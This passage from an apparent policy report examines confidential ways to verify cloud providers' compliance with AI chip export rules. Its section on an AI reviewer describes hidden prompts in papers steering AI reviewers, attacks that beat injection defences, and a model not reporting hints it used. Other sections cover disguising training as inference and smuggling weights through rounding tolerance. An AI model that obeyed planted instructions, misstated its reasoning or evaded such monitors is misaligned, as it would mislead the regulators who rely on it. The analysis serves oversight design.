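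Some registers show their data on a website but don't sign it. *DECO* (2019) shows how to use such data without the website's help. On an ordinary encrypted connection, the user and the website share a secret key, so the user could forge the website's answer afterwards. DECO splits the user's copy of the key between the user and the verifier until the user has committed to the answer. The user can then prove a statement about that answer in zero knowledge. In one test case, a student proves from a record on a university website that they are over 18.

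C could use this method to prove what the Luxembourg register shows about its owner. But the verifier has to take part while the connection is open, and a verifier that colludes with the user can help forge the answer. Since C and the provider may both want a "yes", the bureau or a neutral party would have to be the verifier.

### Customers missing from the table

Checking signatures does not detect a customer that the provider leaves out. If a customer E from a listed country rents 120 H100s, or 1.9 million TPP, the total is 12.2 million. If the provider omits E, every row in the table can still be true and properly signed, but the proof shows 10.3 million. The check covers only the customers in the table, and the bureau needs to know whether all customers stay below the limit.

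The provider can reduce this doubt by accounting for all of its chips. Suppose the chip exporter signs a statement that it delivered 1,600 H100s to the site. The circuit can require the rows to add up to 1,600, including rows for chips that are idle, broken or in the provider's own use. The four customers rent 1,410, so the provider has to explain the other 190. To hide E, it would have to make a specific false claim that an inspector can test, for instance that E's chips are idle. But the exporter's figure does not include chips the provider bought elsewhere, so someone may also have to count the machines.

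The electricity meter provides another check, though it is better at revealing large omissions than small ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts under load and roughly a tenth of that when idle. If E's 120 chips ran at full power while the provider called them idle, the site would use about 76 kilowatts more than expected. That is less than 8% of what the 1,410 declared chips can draw, so ordinary changes in the other customers' workloads could hide it.

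Payments are harder to disguise. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, E would pay about $2.1 million a year. An auditor who compared the provider's income with the table would find money without a matching row. To avoid this, E could pay through another company, or the provider could record the money and the chips under C's name. If the provider had to show each customer its own row, C might notice the extra chips. If the bureau also required countersignatures, C would have to sign the false row.

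None of these records is reliable alone, but a provider that hides E has to keep all of them consistent, including some that outsiders control. The exporter, the electricity company and the auditor could each sign a single figure for the circuit to compare. Somebody would still have to decide whether a small mismatch means fraud or a batch of broken chips.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

Counting chips does not reveal what they compute. D could declare all of its 190 chips and secretly train a language model on some of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves an AI cluster, because a secret computation is of little use if its results cannot get out.

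A gateway device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would hash the contents of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator would store the traffic itself. The verifier would later pick some hashes at random. The operator would then have to produce the matching data and rerun the computation in a secure facility to show that the declared work gives those results. As with AFTune's spot checks, finding rare false records would take thousands of checks.

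Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter diverts part of the light in a fibre, which gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the site. To stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic, the device replaces the arbitrary numbers in some packet fields with random numbers that both sides create together. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, so neither can choose the result. The device also sends packets on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise signal through the gaps between them.

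An AI model's answers are harder to clean. Rounding differences make it difficult to repeat a computation exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations. The operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in every token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, the 1,410 chips in the example data centre would need about 11 months. Software that repeats computations exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

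Nobody has built the device yet, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Inspectors would have to make sure the cluster has no other cable or radio link, and the design does not cover chips at undeclared sites.

It also suits a company that runs its own AI model better than it suits a cloud provider. In the example data centre, the stored traffic would belong to A, B, C and D. If the provider kept a readable copy, it would hold a larger confidential archive than any custodian would need. If the customers kept the data themselves, the bureau could not check a customer that had gone out of business.

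### Issuers as custodians

Whether an issuer is in effect a custodian depends on what it has to collect. Company registers and LEI issuers mostly work with records that companies file anyway, so their signatures create few new confidential files. An identity verifier or audit firm that reads C's shareholder agreements and signs "not in a listed country" acts as a custodian for that one fact. An auditor who searches the provider's bank statements for missing customers comes even closer to being a custodian, because they see the whole customer list.

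Dividing the work among several issuers with narrow roles still protects confidentiality. The firm that traces C's owners does not need to know how many chips C rents or that A exists, and the exporter knows how many chips it delivered but not who uses them. A thief would have to break into several organisations to collect the information that a single custodian would hold. If several firms compete to trace owners, C can also avoid one that works for its rivals.

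Splitting the facts among several issuers helps less with accuracy. A custodian with all the files might notice that C, supposedly an Irish software company, pays its bills from a bank in Shenzhen. Issuers that each see only some of the files may notice nothing unusual, and one false signature is enough to lower the total from 19.3 million to 10.3 million. If five issuers each had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be almost 10%. The bureau could require two independent issuers for the facts that change the total most, such as the location of C's parent, but C would then have to show its ownership files to two firms instead of one.

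## Vetting judgments that are hard to write as rules

Two issuers who examine C's ownership files will usually agree on which company is at the top and where it has its headquarters. They may well disagree about whether a Shenzhen investor without shares controls C in practice, or whether D's software still counts as a recommender system after a year of changes. The export rule mixes questions of this kind with plain arithmetic:

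| Element of the rule | Type | Obstacle to code |
|---|---|---|
| TPP sum, compared with 12 million | computable | none |
| Whether a country is on the list | computable | none |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | computable after a decision | someone has to find the company at the top |
| Linked data centres | computable after a decision | someone has to judge whether the sites work as a unified whole |
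| Control in substance | open-ended | depends on context, such as loans and private agreements |
| "Knowledge" | open-ended | depends on what people knew or avoided learning |
| Unresolved red flags | open-ended | the evidence has no fixed list |
| Commercial recommender system | open-ended | unclear at the edges, and customers adapt to any test |

### The exemption for customer D

The data centre stays below the threshold only if D's 190 chips qualify for the exemption. Without it, the total is 13.3 million TPP.

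Suppose D runs a short-video app. Its software chooses which video to show next, so it is clearly a recommender system. D then adds a language model that writes a description of every video, because the descriptions improve the choices. Later, D lets users chat with the same model, which suggests videos but also helps with homework and writes code. D's engineers could truthfully call each step an improvement to the recommender system, and nobody can say exactly when it became something else.

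Technical features don't clearly separate recommender systems from large language models either. Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta, in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), describe recommender systems with up to 1.5 trillion parameters, built much like large language models. A limit on size or a ban on certain model designs would therefore exclude some genuine recommender systems.

Another question is whether the exemption applies to chips or to customers. If it applies chip by chip, D could train a language model on 107 of its 190 chips and the total would stay below 12 million TPP. If D loses the whole exemption by running one non-exempt job, using even a single chip for that job adds all 3.0 million TPP to the total.

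### What usage data reveal

Heim and colleagues write that providers' existing records can indicate the type of a workload, but that determining more detailed facts, such as which data a customer trains on, requires access to the customer's code and data. They also name evasion as an unsolved problem.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the electric current of graphics processors with a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around a cable. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it was not trained on. Training was easy to recognise because the regular updates of the model's weights leave a pattern in the current. The operator can falsify the readings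 that a chip reports about itself, but has less control over a probe someone else owns.

At 97% accuracy, the classifier would still produce roughly 190,000 wrong labels per chip each year if applied to D, since a year contains about 6.3 million five-second intervals. Combining many recordings removes random errors, but if the classifier mislabels one of D's programs, it will probably do so every time.

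The bigger problem is that these classes do not match the legal category. D has to train its recommender system, so correctly detecting training does not show that D broke the rule. Detecting inference does not show that D complied either, because D could be running a finished language model for an unrelated business. To settle D's case, a classifier would have to distinguish recommender systems from all other AI, including language models that do both jobs.

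Customers also adapt to detectors, so Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training as inference and recorded another 680 traces. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses chip readings that software can collect without slowing the chip. Of the 93 training workloads in its data, 59 were disguised as inference or as something other than AI. Testing on disguised workloads is the right approach, but these tests cover only disguises that the researchers thought of. D can try new ones on its own chips until the detector's output changes.

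More detailed measurements can slow the computation considerably. WAVE, a method cited in the same work, identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy but makes the computation take 13 to 54 times as long. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signs of activity that remain useful when neither the chip nor the computer around it is trustworthy. Such signs could reveal that D's supposedly idle chips are busy, which is useful for counting the hardware but gives little information about what the chips are computing.

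### Red flags and "knowledge"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the export regulations lists 19 red flags, or warning signs. One is a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, such as several sophisticated lasers ordered by a small bakery. Others are a customer with little business background and a buyer who offers cash for something that people normally finance. In May 2025 the bureau published 11 more for advanced chips, including a customer with almost no online presence.

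A program can check some of these signs, but it can only look for signs that somebody has described in advance. The bureau describes its lists as illustrative, not complete, and an exporter has to notice any abnormal circumstance that should make it suspicious. For example, the provider should notice if C's engineers ask for support only during office hours in Shenzhen, or if C's supposed director cannot name its products, although neither sign is listed.

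Next, the exporter has to investigate the warning sign and decide whether the customer's explanation is convincing. Suppose C has two employees and rents 569 chips, which cost about $10 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. C explains that investors have just given it $30 million. A program can confirm that C submitted a signed investment contract, but a person has to ask why investors would give that much to two people and judge whether the answer makes sense for this kind of business.

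"Knowledge" is harder still because, under the guidance, a firm can be liable for what one employee knows. If D's manager tells one of the provider's salespeople over dinner that the company is building a chatbot, the provider may have knowledge of it even if its records don't mention it. A proof about the customer table can't rule out such a conversation.

The guidance also warns firms not to "self-blind" by blocking information that would normally reach them, and it treats a policy of avoiding "bad" information as usually making a violation worse. This adds to the legal doubt about a provider that accepts a zero-knowledge proof and never learns who C's parent is. The provider's lawyers could argue that the proof is better evidence than a customer's word, which exporters may ordinarily rely on when there are no red flags. The bureau could reply that the parent's name would normally reach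 a provider, because other providers ask for it.

### Names that almost match

Exact matching misses alternative spellings, so most programs that compare customers' names with sanctions lists calculate a similarity score. A simple method is to count the letters that have to be changed, added or removed to turn one name into the other, divide by the length of the longer name, and subtract the result from 1.

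The Chinese surname 陈 is usually written Chen in Mandarin, Chan in Cantonese and Tan in Hokkien, which many families in Singapore and Malaysia speak. Chan differs from Chen by one letter in four, so it scores 0.75 against Chen, while Tan scores 0.25. Cheng, a different surname, scores 0.80. A provider that sets its limit at 0.78 would therefore match Chen with Cheng but miss Chan and Tan. Better programs account for transliteration and also compare addresses and dates of birth, but each addition brings its own errors. Hundreds of unrelated companies may share an office tower, for example.

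In banking, estimates of the share of alerts that are false often exceed 90%. This happens even with a fairly accurate program, because real matches are rare. Suppose a large provider has 2,000 customers and two of them are fronts for listed companies. A program that detects 90% of fronts and wrongly flags 2% of other customers will produce about 40 false alerts and two real ones. In a confidential check, a person has to open the customer's file after every alert, so the 40 innocent customers lose their privacy.

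In a 2025 study at the US Federal Reserve, Jeffrey Allen and Max Hatfield found that, on average, language models produced 92% fewer false positives and detected 11% more true matches than the best conventional matching program they tested. A reduction of that size would cut the 40 false alerts to about three. The models were more than 10,000 times slower, which is a problem for payments but not for a provider that accepts a few new customers a day. However, better name matching does not help when a front company's name has nothing in common with its owner's.

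### Speedmatrix

Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that built data centres around Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). YTL Power denies helping China obtain the chips and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau, 2026, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*). Alibaba called the allegation "groundless" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*).

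If the report is right, a check of YTL's customer table would have missed the arrangement. YTL's customer was Speedmatrix, whose parent was in Singapore, so L would have been 0. Company registers would have confirmed both facts. Malaysian officials visited the sites, but Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, reports that the ministry described these visits as routine checks on a company that imported its own chips. Such a visit can show that the chips are still in Malaysia, but not who is using them over the network.

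The November rule is broad enough to cover such an arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it applies to "direct or indirect" access to computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a company from a listed country. It is less clear whether earlier arrangements broke the law. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about their legal status significant but contestable.

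The size of the business was the easy part to judge. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of 110 internal records from 2024 and 2025. One supplementary agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 717 million TPP, or 60 times the threshold. Even if it refers to 4-bit operations and includes the doubled speed that chip makers advertise for certain matrices, it equals about 90 million TPP, which is still above the threshold.

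Control is much harder to assess. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba, is recorded as a customer with two refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion. Speedmatrix's six largest listed hardware orders total about $2.5 billion. Some entries overlap and not all describe completed deals, so the comparison is rough. But a customer whose deposits could pay for a supplier's hardware may have great influence over that supplier without owning any shares in it. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) also traces the money between the two groups rather than the shareholdings.

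A rule based on shareholdings can also fail to identify who controls a company. If three investors hold 49%, 49% and 2% of a company that decides by majority vote, any two of them can outvote the third, so the 2% holder has as much voting power as each of the others. If the two larger investors agree to vote together, the 2% holder has none. That agreement may be a private letter or a conversation, which no register will contain.

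The records also show that one agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules and that Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. This may be a coincidence, but a human investigator would at least ask whether Speedmatrix bought the servers for Apex. A program would flag the match only if somebody had thought to make it compare those two numbers.

Human judgment has limits too. Reuters had the records but could not establish who ultimately used all the equipment or which deals went ahead. Megaspeed was created in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A custodian paid for quick approvals might have vetted Megaspeed no better.

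### Open texture

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why even careful drafting leaves such questions open. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but people can disagree about whether it covers roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this the "open texture" of rules. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they would want in the cases they missed. If a child brings a toy car to the park, somebody has to decide then whether the child's fun matters more than other visitors' quiet.

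The bureau is in the same position with D. When a recommender system also writes computer code, the purpose of the exemption conflicts with the purpose of the rule, and the bureau would have to choose between them even if the programming were better.

Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, argued in 1958 that a rule's purpose matters even when its words seem clear. Suppose veterans want to put a working military truck in a park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the park's ban on vehicles was meant to exclude it. If Fuller is right, code can give a wrong answer even in an apparently easy case. A Chinese university hospital that rents 800 chips to study tumours would fail the circuit's test, though its work has little to do with the bureau's stated concerns. The export rule addresses such cases by letting the hospital's provider apply for a licence.

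Hart also thought that most cases are clear, and that rules would be useless otherwise. A and B, for example, clearly belong in the sum. How much human judgment a customer check needs therefore depends on how many customers resemble D, and the bureau can influence that number by how it writes the rule.

### Rules, standards and code

Legal scholars distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow explains the difference by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, while a judge or official applying a standard decides what was excessive after the event.

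This allows a simple comparison of costs. Let F be the cost of writing the law and a the cost of applying it once, with r for a rule and s for a standard. The rule is cheaper if the number of cases n is large enough:

n > (F_r − F_s)/(a_s − a_r)

If a precise definition of recommender systems costs $2 million more to write than a vague one, and each individual review costs $20,000 more than an automatic check, the precise definition pays for itself after 100 reviews. Few companies rent computing power on this scale, so individual reviews may be affordable for a long time. This calculation leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, which is probably larger than the cost of either the definition or the reviews when national security is at stake.

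Even a written rule can be hard to program. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the same recording of a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked them to automate enforcement of the speed limit. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every measurement above the limit. The programmers had to decide how long a violation lasts and how much excess to tolerate, which the law had left to the police. A legally reviewed specification made the results more similar but not identical. A programmer coding the bureau's threshold today would face the same problem, because the rule doesn't specify how to count customers.

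Supporters of law as code say that translating rules into code helps because the programmer's questions expose ambiguities before they harm anyone. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko developed Catala, a programming language for statutes, and found an error in the French government's family benefits software when they translated the law. Code also treats identical inputs identically and lets a company test a plan before signing a contract. In confidential checks, a machine can apply the code to files without any official reading them.

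Critics reply that the programmer may change the law without anyone noticing. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare payments with tax records from 2015 onwards. The law based payments on a person's income in each fortnight, but the program spread annual income evenly over the year. The scheme unlawfully demanded repayments from more than 400,000 people, many of whom had worked for only part of the year. They could at least see the amount and dispute it, whereas a cloud customer that fails a sealed check might learn only that it failed.

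Both sides are right about different parts of the table. Like the TPP sum, the French benefit formula is a calculation that prose only obscures. Robodebt, however, used an easily calculated number in place of a fact that somebody needed to find out. A circuit that accepted electricity patterns as proof that a customer was running a recommender system would do the same.

### Replacing judgment with a bright line

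Lawmakers can remove most of the judgment by choosing a test that is easy to apply, if they accept that it will cover some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. For example, the bureau could abolish the exemption for recommender systems. The data centre would then need a licence even if D only suggests videos.

The bureau could instead exempt every customer with less than 3.5 million TPP, regardless of what its chips compute. D could then train a language model openly. Running at 40% of their peak speed, its 190 chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in a year, almost three times as many as Meta needed to train its largest Llama 2 model in 2023. The most advanced models take far more, so the bureau might consider this acceptable. But a group that wanted more computing power could set up several customers, each below the limit, and the bureau would again have to find out who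 controls them.

Ownership rules show the same trade-off. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls on blacklisted companies to firms in which such companies own at least 50%. A computer can apply this test to a table of shareholders, but a blacklisted company with a 49% stake and a friendly partner would escape it. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postpones the rule until 10 January 2027.

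Companies also set their own bright-line rules. Bitdeer AI Cloud blocks traffic from network addresses in Country Group D:5, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules*. The block stops a French engineer visiting Shanghai but not the Dublin office of a Shenzhen group, and anyone can hide their location with a VPN. Bitdeer also strengthened its customer reviews, which suggests it doesn't consider the block enough.

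### Signing the judgment

A person can also make the judgment once and sign it, as issuers do with simpler facts. One of the first serious attempts to program a statute also left such judgments to people. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues translated much of the British Nationality Act into a logic program but left phrases such as "good character" undefined. The user supplied the answer, and the program calculated the consequences.

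An examiner would read D's code, interview its engineers and sign R_D = 1. Only the examiner would need access to D's secrets, and the provider could reuse the signed value in later proofs.

The US blacklist works in a similar way. Officials considered the evidence on Megaspeed and added seven companies, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex, to the bureau's Entity List. After that, others only had to check names against the list. Malaysia's investment authority planned to advise all data centre operators not to host or serve these companies. One operator, DayOne, ended its relationship with Speedmatrix, as Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports. But the listing came more than three years after Megaspeed was created, and someone can found a new, unlisted company in a few days.

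D's signature would go out of date even faster, because software companies change their programs many times a day. If the examiner signed the hash of one exact program, D would need a new signature after every correction, but if the examiner signed a general description, D could add the chatbot the following week. A reasonable compromise would be a signature that lasts a month, covers named types of jobs, and requires D to promise to report new ones. D could break that promise, but it would then have made a false statement to a named person, which is easier to punish than a clever reading of a vague rule.

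The bureau could reduce disagreements between examiners by publishing its decisions without the customers' names. After 50 decisions on recommender systems with chat functions, examiners would have a much better idea of where the boundary is, but so would anyone who wanted to stay just inside it.

### An AI model as the reviewer

An AI model could make the judgment without any person reading D's files. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues propose this in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025). Two parties agree on a capable model and give it their secrets, and it returns only the agreed kind of answer. Strict limits govern what information can enter and leave, and the model keeps nothing after answering. The parties can ask questions that nobody knows how to write as a circuit, but they must rely on the model's competence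 and the system around it instead of the mathematical guarantees of a cryptographic protocol.

In the data-centre example, the model would run in an enclave at an independent host. D would send its source code, job logs and product plans, and the model would output "recommender", "not a recommender" or "unclear". It could process thousands of pages in minutes and, unlike a human reviewer, could not later be hired by an interested party. It could also use unusual clues, such as two contracts for exactly 2,248 machines.

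But D writes the documents, so it can write them to influence the model. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give positive assessments, some in white text on a white background. Converting every page to an image and reading only what a person could see would defeat this trick, but not persuasive text in plain sight, such as a code comment that calls the language model a "ranking component". Later in 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against malicious instructions and jailbreaks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Current models are more capable, but those defences had also looked strong until they faced attacks designed specifically for them.

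D will want to inspect the reviewing model before handing over its secrets, but if it can obtain a copy, it can revise its documents until the copy answers "recommender". If the bureau keeps the model secret, D has to trust that it contains no instruction to leak those secrets. D could be required to commit to its documents before one of several approved models is chosen at random. It would then have to prepare for all of them, although documents that mislead one model often mislead others. The model would also judge only the code that D submitted, so somebody would still have to confirm that D's chips run that code.

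Unstable answers are another weakness. In 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested leading models on 500 difficult legal questions from real cases. The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, even with random variation switched off as far as possible. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes how numbers round. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab showed the same year that engineers can remove this effect and get 1,000 identical answers out of 1,000.

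If answers vary, a customer can try again. Suppose the model correctly rejects D 80% of the time. After ten independent attempts, D has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one "recommender". The bureau could allow only one submission a month, or take the majority of nine runs, which would lower the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to about 2% if the errors were independent. They probably would not be, because all nine runs would have the same misleading comment in their input. Making the software repeatable ensures that the same submission gets the same answer, but D could still reword one paragraph and get a different result.

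The bureau would also need examples with known answers to measure how often the model is wrong. The rule is only a few weeks old, so hardly any settled cases can exist. Human examiners would first have to decide a fair number of cases to test the model against.

A rejected customer will want reasons, but these can reveal information the system was supposed to hide. The bureau would learn about D's products if it received a page of explanation, and D might learn from one which signs the bureau looks for. Sending the reasons only to D, with the bureau's secret criteria removed, protects most of this information but leaves D with an incomplete explanation.

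The model's explanation may not be its real reason either. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answers and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average. A model acting as a reviewer should therefore have to cite the lines of code or pages of a contract that support its answer. A person hearing D's appeal can check those passages even if the model's account of its reasoning is unreliable, but will need access to at least part of D's files.

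This suggests using the model to sort cases rather than to decide all of them. If it found 90 of 100 customers clearly exempt or clearly not exempt, human examiners would have to read only the other ten customers' files. They should also read the files of about five of the 90, chosen at random, so that the bureau can measure the model's errors and a visit from an examiner does not automatically mark a customer as suspicious.

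## Investigations, errors and liability after the check

Customers that fail a check will want to appeal, and some that pass will come under suspicion later. A custodian can deal with both because it has kept the files. A zero-knowledge proof, an MPC run or an enclave leaves little more than a verdict behind, unless its designers decide who keeps the rest. Four situations require data from the time of the check:

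| Situation | Data that must still exist | Who can reach them | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer wrongly refused | its documents, the refusal, versions of the list and program | customer, provider, reviewer | appeal procedure |
| Customer that passed, later suspected | ownership papers, correspondence, payments | provider, issuer, investigators | inspection powers, subpoena |
| New list or rule | current and past customer tables | provider | the new rule or a request from the bureau |
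| Forged proof | tables and random numbers behind old roots | provider | condition for accepting proofs |

### What providers already have to keep

US export rules limit how far a provider can do away with the files. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* requires companies to keep their records of a transaction for five years from the latest of several dates, including the export, any later transfer or diversion the company knows about, and the end of the transaction. If a provider bought chips in 2027 and its contract with C counted as part of the same transaction and ended in 2030, it would have to keep the files until 2035. The logistics company C.H. Robinson lists memoranda, notes, correspondence, contracts and account books among the records that companies must keep.

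Once a government agency asks for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, however old it is. A system that deletes files automatically therefore needs a way to suspend deletion.

It is less certain that these duties cover everything about a rental. Wiley Rein reads the November rule as narrowing but not abolishing the bureau's old exemption for remote access. But a provider that may have to show due diligence will still want the files for its own defence.

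These duties cause little trouble if the provider is allowed to see its customers' files. The provider keeps the files, and because of the proof it doesn't have to send them to the bureau or the chip exporter. The duties are harder to meet under the stronger aim, that nobody sees the files, because a provider that has never learned the name of C's parent has no document to keep. C and its issuer have the documents, possibly in a country where US rules are hard to enforce.

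### Appeals against a refusal

Suppose the bureau's secret watch list contains a director named Chen, and a matching program flags a new applicant, F, whose director is called Cheng. The provider rejects F. Because F never becomes a customer, it does not appear in the customer table, and the published roots do not commit the provider to any record of it. The provider would need a second hash tree for refusals, recording F's details, the result, and the versions of the list and the program.

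The provider would probably have to keep the underlying papers in any case, because the record-keeping duty extends to negotiations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR Part 762* exempts a mere inquiry that the company turns down, unless a reasonably prudent exporter would have expected the proposed deal to lead to a violation. That exception may well apply to a provider that refuses F because of a watch list.

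F can ask a company register to correct a mistake, and can refute a mistaken match by showing a reviewer its director's passport. A secret list is much harder to challenge. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park propose a cryptographic way to hold officials to laws that the public cannot read. Their proposal uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify that officials' recorded actions agree with the secret rulings of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, according to *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018).

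The bureau could do the same with its watch list. It would publish a commitment to the list every month and prove to F that the match came from an entry in the last version published before F applied. F would then know that nobody had added the entry afterwards to justify the refusal.

*Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a prototype for criminal trials that lets a defence expert challenge the results of police software and verify the answers while the software stays secret. F's expert could use something similar to ask whether the program would have flagged F with a different director. The bureau would again have to limit the number of questions.

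These methods show that officials followed a fixed procedure. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues, uses zero-knowledge proofs mainly for the same purpose. An authority commits to its policy in advance and later proves that each decision followed from it, so outsiders can rule out arbitrary choices without seeing the policy. Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code.

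Kim's objection applies to F, which may use the same formula for every name and still flag mostly people with common Chinese surnames. Detecting this requires comparing many refusals with what later turned out to be true, which is another reason to keep a table of the refusals.

A proof that F matched an entry does not show that the entry belonged on the list. In some British cases involving secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and argues for the person affected, but generally may not discuss it with them. An appeal against a watch-list entry would need someone in a similar role.

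### A customer that passed and later comes under suspicion

C passes the check in January with a parent company in Dublin, and in October an informant tells the bureau about the group in Shenzhen. Investigators want to know whether C lied, the issuer was careless or the provider knew. They cannot tell from the customer table, but they might be able to from emails, payment records and the original ownership papers.

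The bureau can inspect records that the export rules require, and it can issue subpoenas. But many of the data centres are outside the United States, so the bureau may have to rely on the local government or on the provider's wish to keep buying chips.

If the provider never saw C's ownership papers, C may hold the only complete copy and has an incentive to lose it. A sealed record would preserve a second copy. C encrypts the papers when it signs up, and the provider stores the encrypted file but cannot read it. But an official who held the key could read every customer's papers. Threshold opening divides this power among several key holders.

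### Opening a sealed record with three of five shares

Suppose five holders share a key so that any three can use it. The method is Shamir's again, but with a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. In a small example, the holders use remainders after division by 11 and the parabola 8 + 2x + 2x². The secret key is 8, the value at x = 0, and the holders receive the values at 1 to 5:

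| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 could calculate the key from their shares:

key = 3·s_1 − 3·s_2 + s_3

This gives 3 − 27 + 10 = −14, or 8 after adding 11 twice. Holders 1 and 2 alone would get −24 plus an unknown number, so every key from 0 to 10 would remain equally likely.

To seal its papers, C needs only the public key. This is 2⁸, which leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 23. (As in the watch-list example, powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.) C picks a random number, 5, and calculates two remainders:

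2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9

3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13

It encrypts the papers with an ordinary cipher, using 13 as the password. Then it attaches the 9 to the encrypted file and deletes the 5 and the 13.

In October the bureau sends the 9 to the holders, together with its reasons for wanting to read the file. If Holders 1, 2 and 3 agree, each raises 9 to the power of their share:

Holder 1: 9¹ = 9

Holder 2: 9⁹ leaves 2

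Holder 3: 9¹⁰ leaves 18

The bureau combines the answers with the same formula as before, except that it multiplies where the formula adds:

9³·18/2³

Here 9³ leaves a remainder of 16, and dividing by 8 means multiplying by 3, because 8·3 = 24, which leaves 1. So 16·18·3 = 864, which leaves 13, the password for C's papers. The holders never assemble the key, so the other customers' records stay encrypted.

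The holders can also create the key jointly. Each chooses a parabola and gives every holder one point on it, and each holder then adds up the points they receive. Unlike in SecureDNA, nobody knows the whole key, even at the start.

C might seal a blank page instead of its papers. A similar trick worked against Clipper, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could attach a bogus version of the field that the agencies needed to find the key, and other Clipper chips would accept it. C should therefore prove in zero knowledge that the sealed file is the one its issuer signed. This proof could take a long time for long documents.

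### What the key holders can and cannot prevent

Threshold opening protects against up to two dishonest or careless holders. If thieves had an independent 5% chance of stealing each holder's share over five years, they would have about a 0.12% chance of getting at least three, compared with 5% for a single custodian with equally weak security. The records also remain readable if two holders lose their shares. In practice the risks are not independent, since a court could order three holders in the same country to cooperate, and one software flaw could expose all five.

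The five holders might be the bureau, a court, a university, an association of cloud providers and an authority in another country. Together they are again a human institution, which has to decide whether an informant's tip justifies opening C's file, answer the bureau's calls and replace members who leave. The holders normally see no files, and even when they approve an opening, only the bureau needs to read the result. That makes them much less attractive to bribe than a custodian's staff, but three holders who collude can read everything in secret.

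### Viewing keys and public logs

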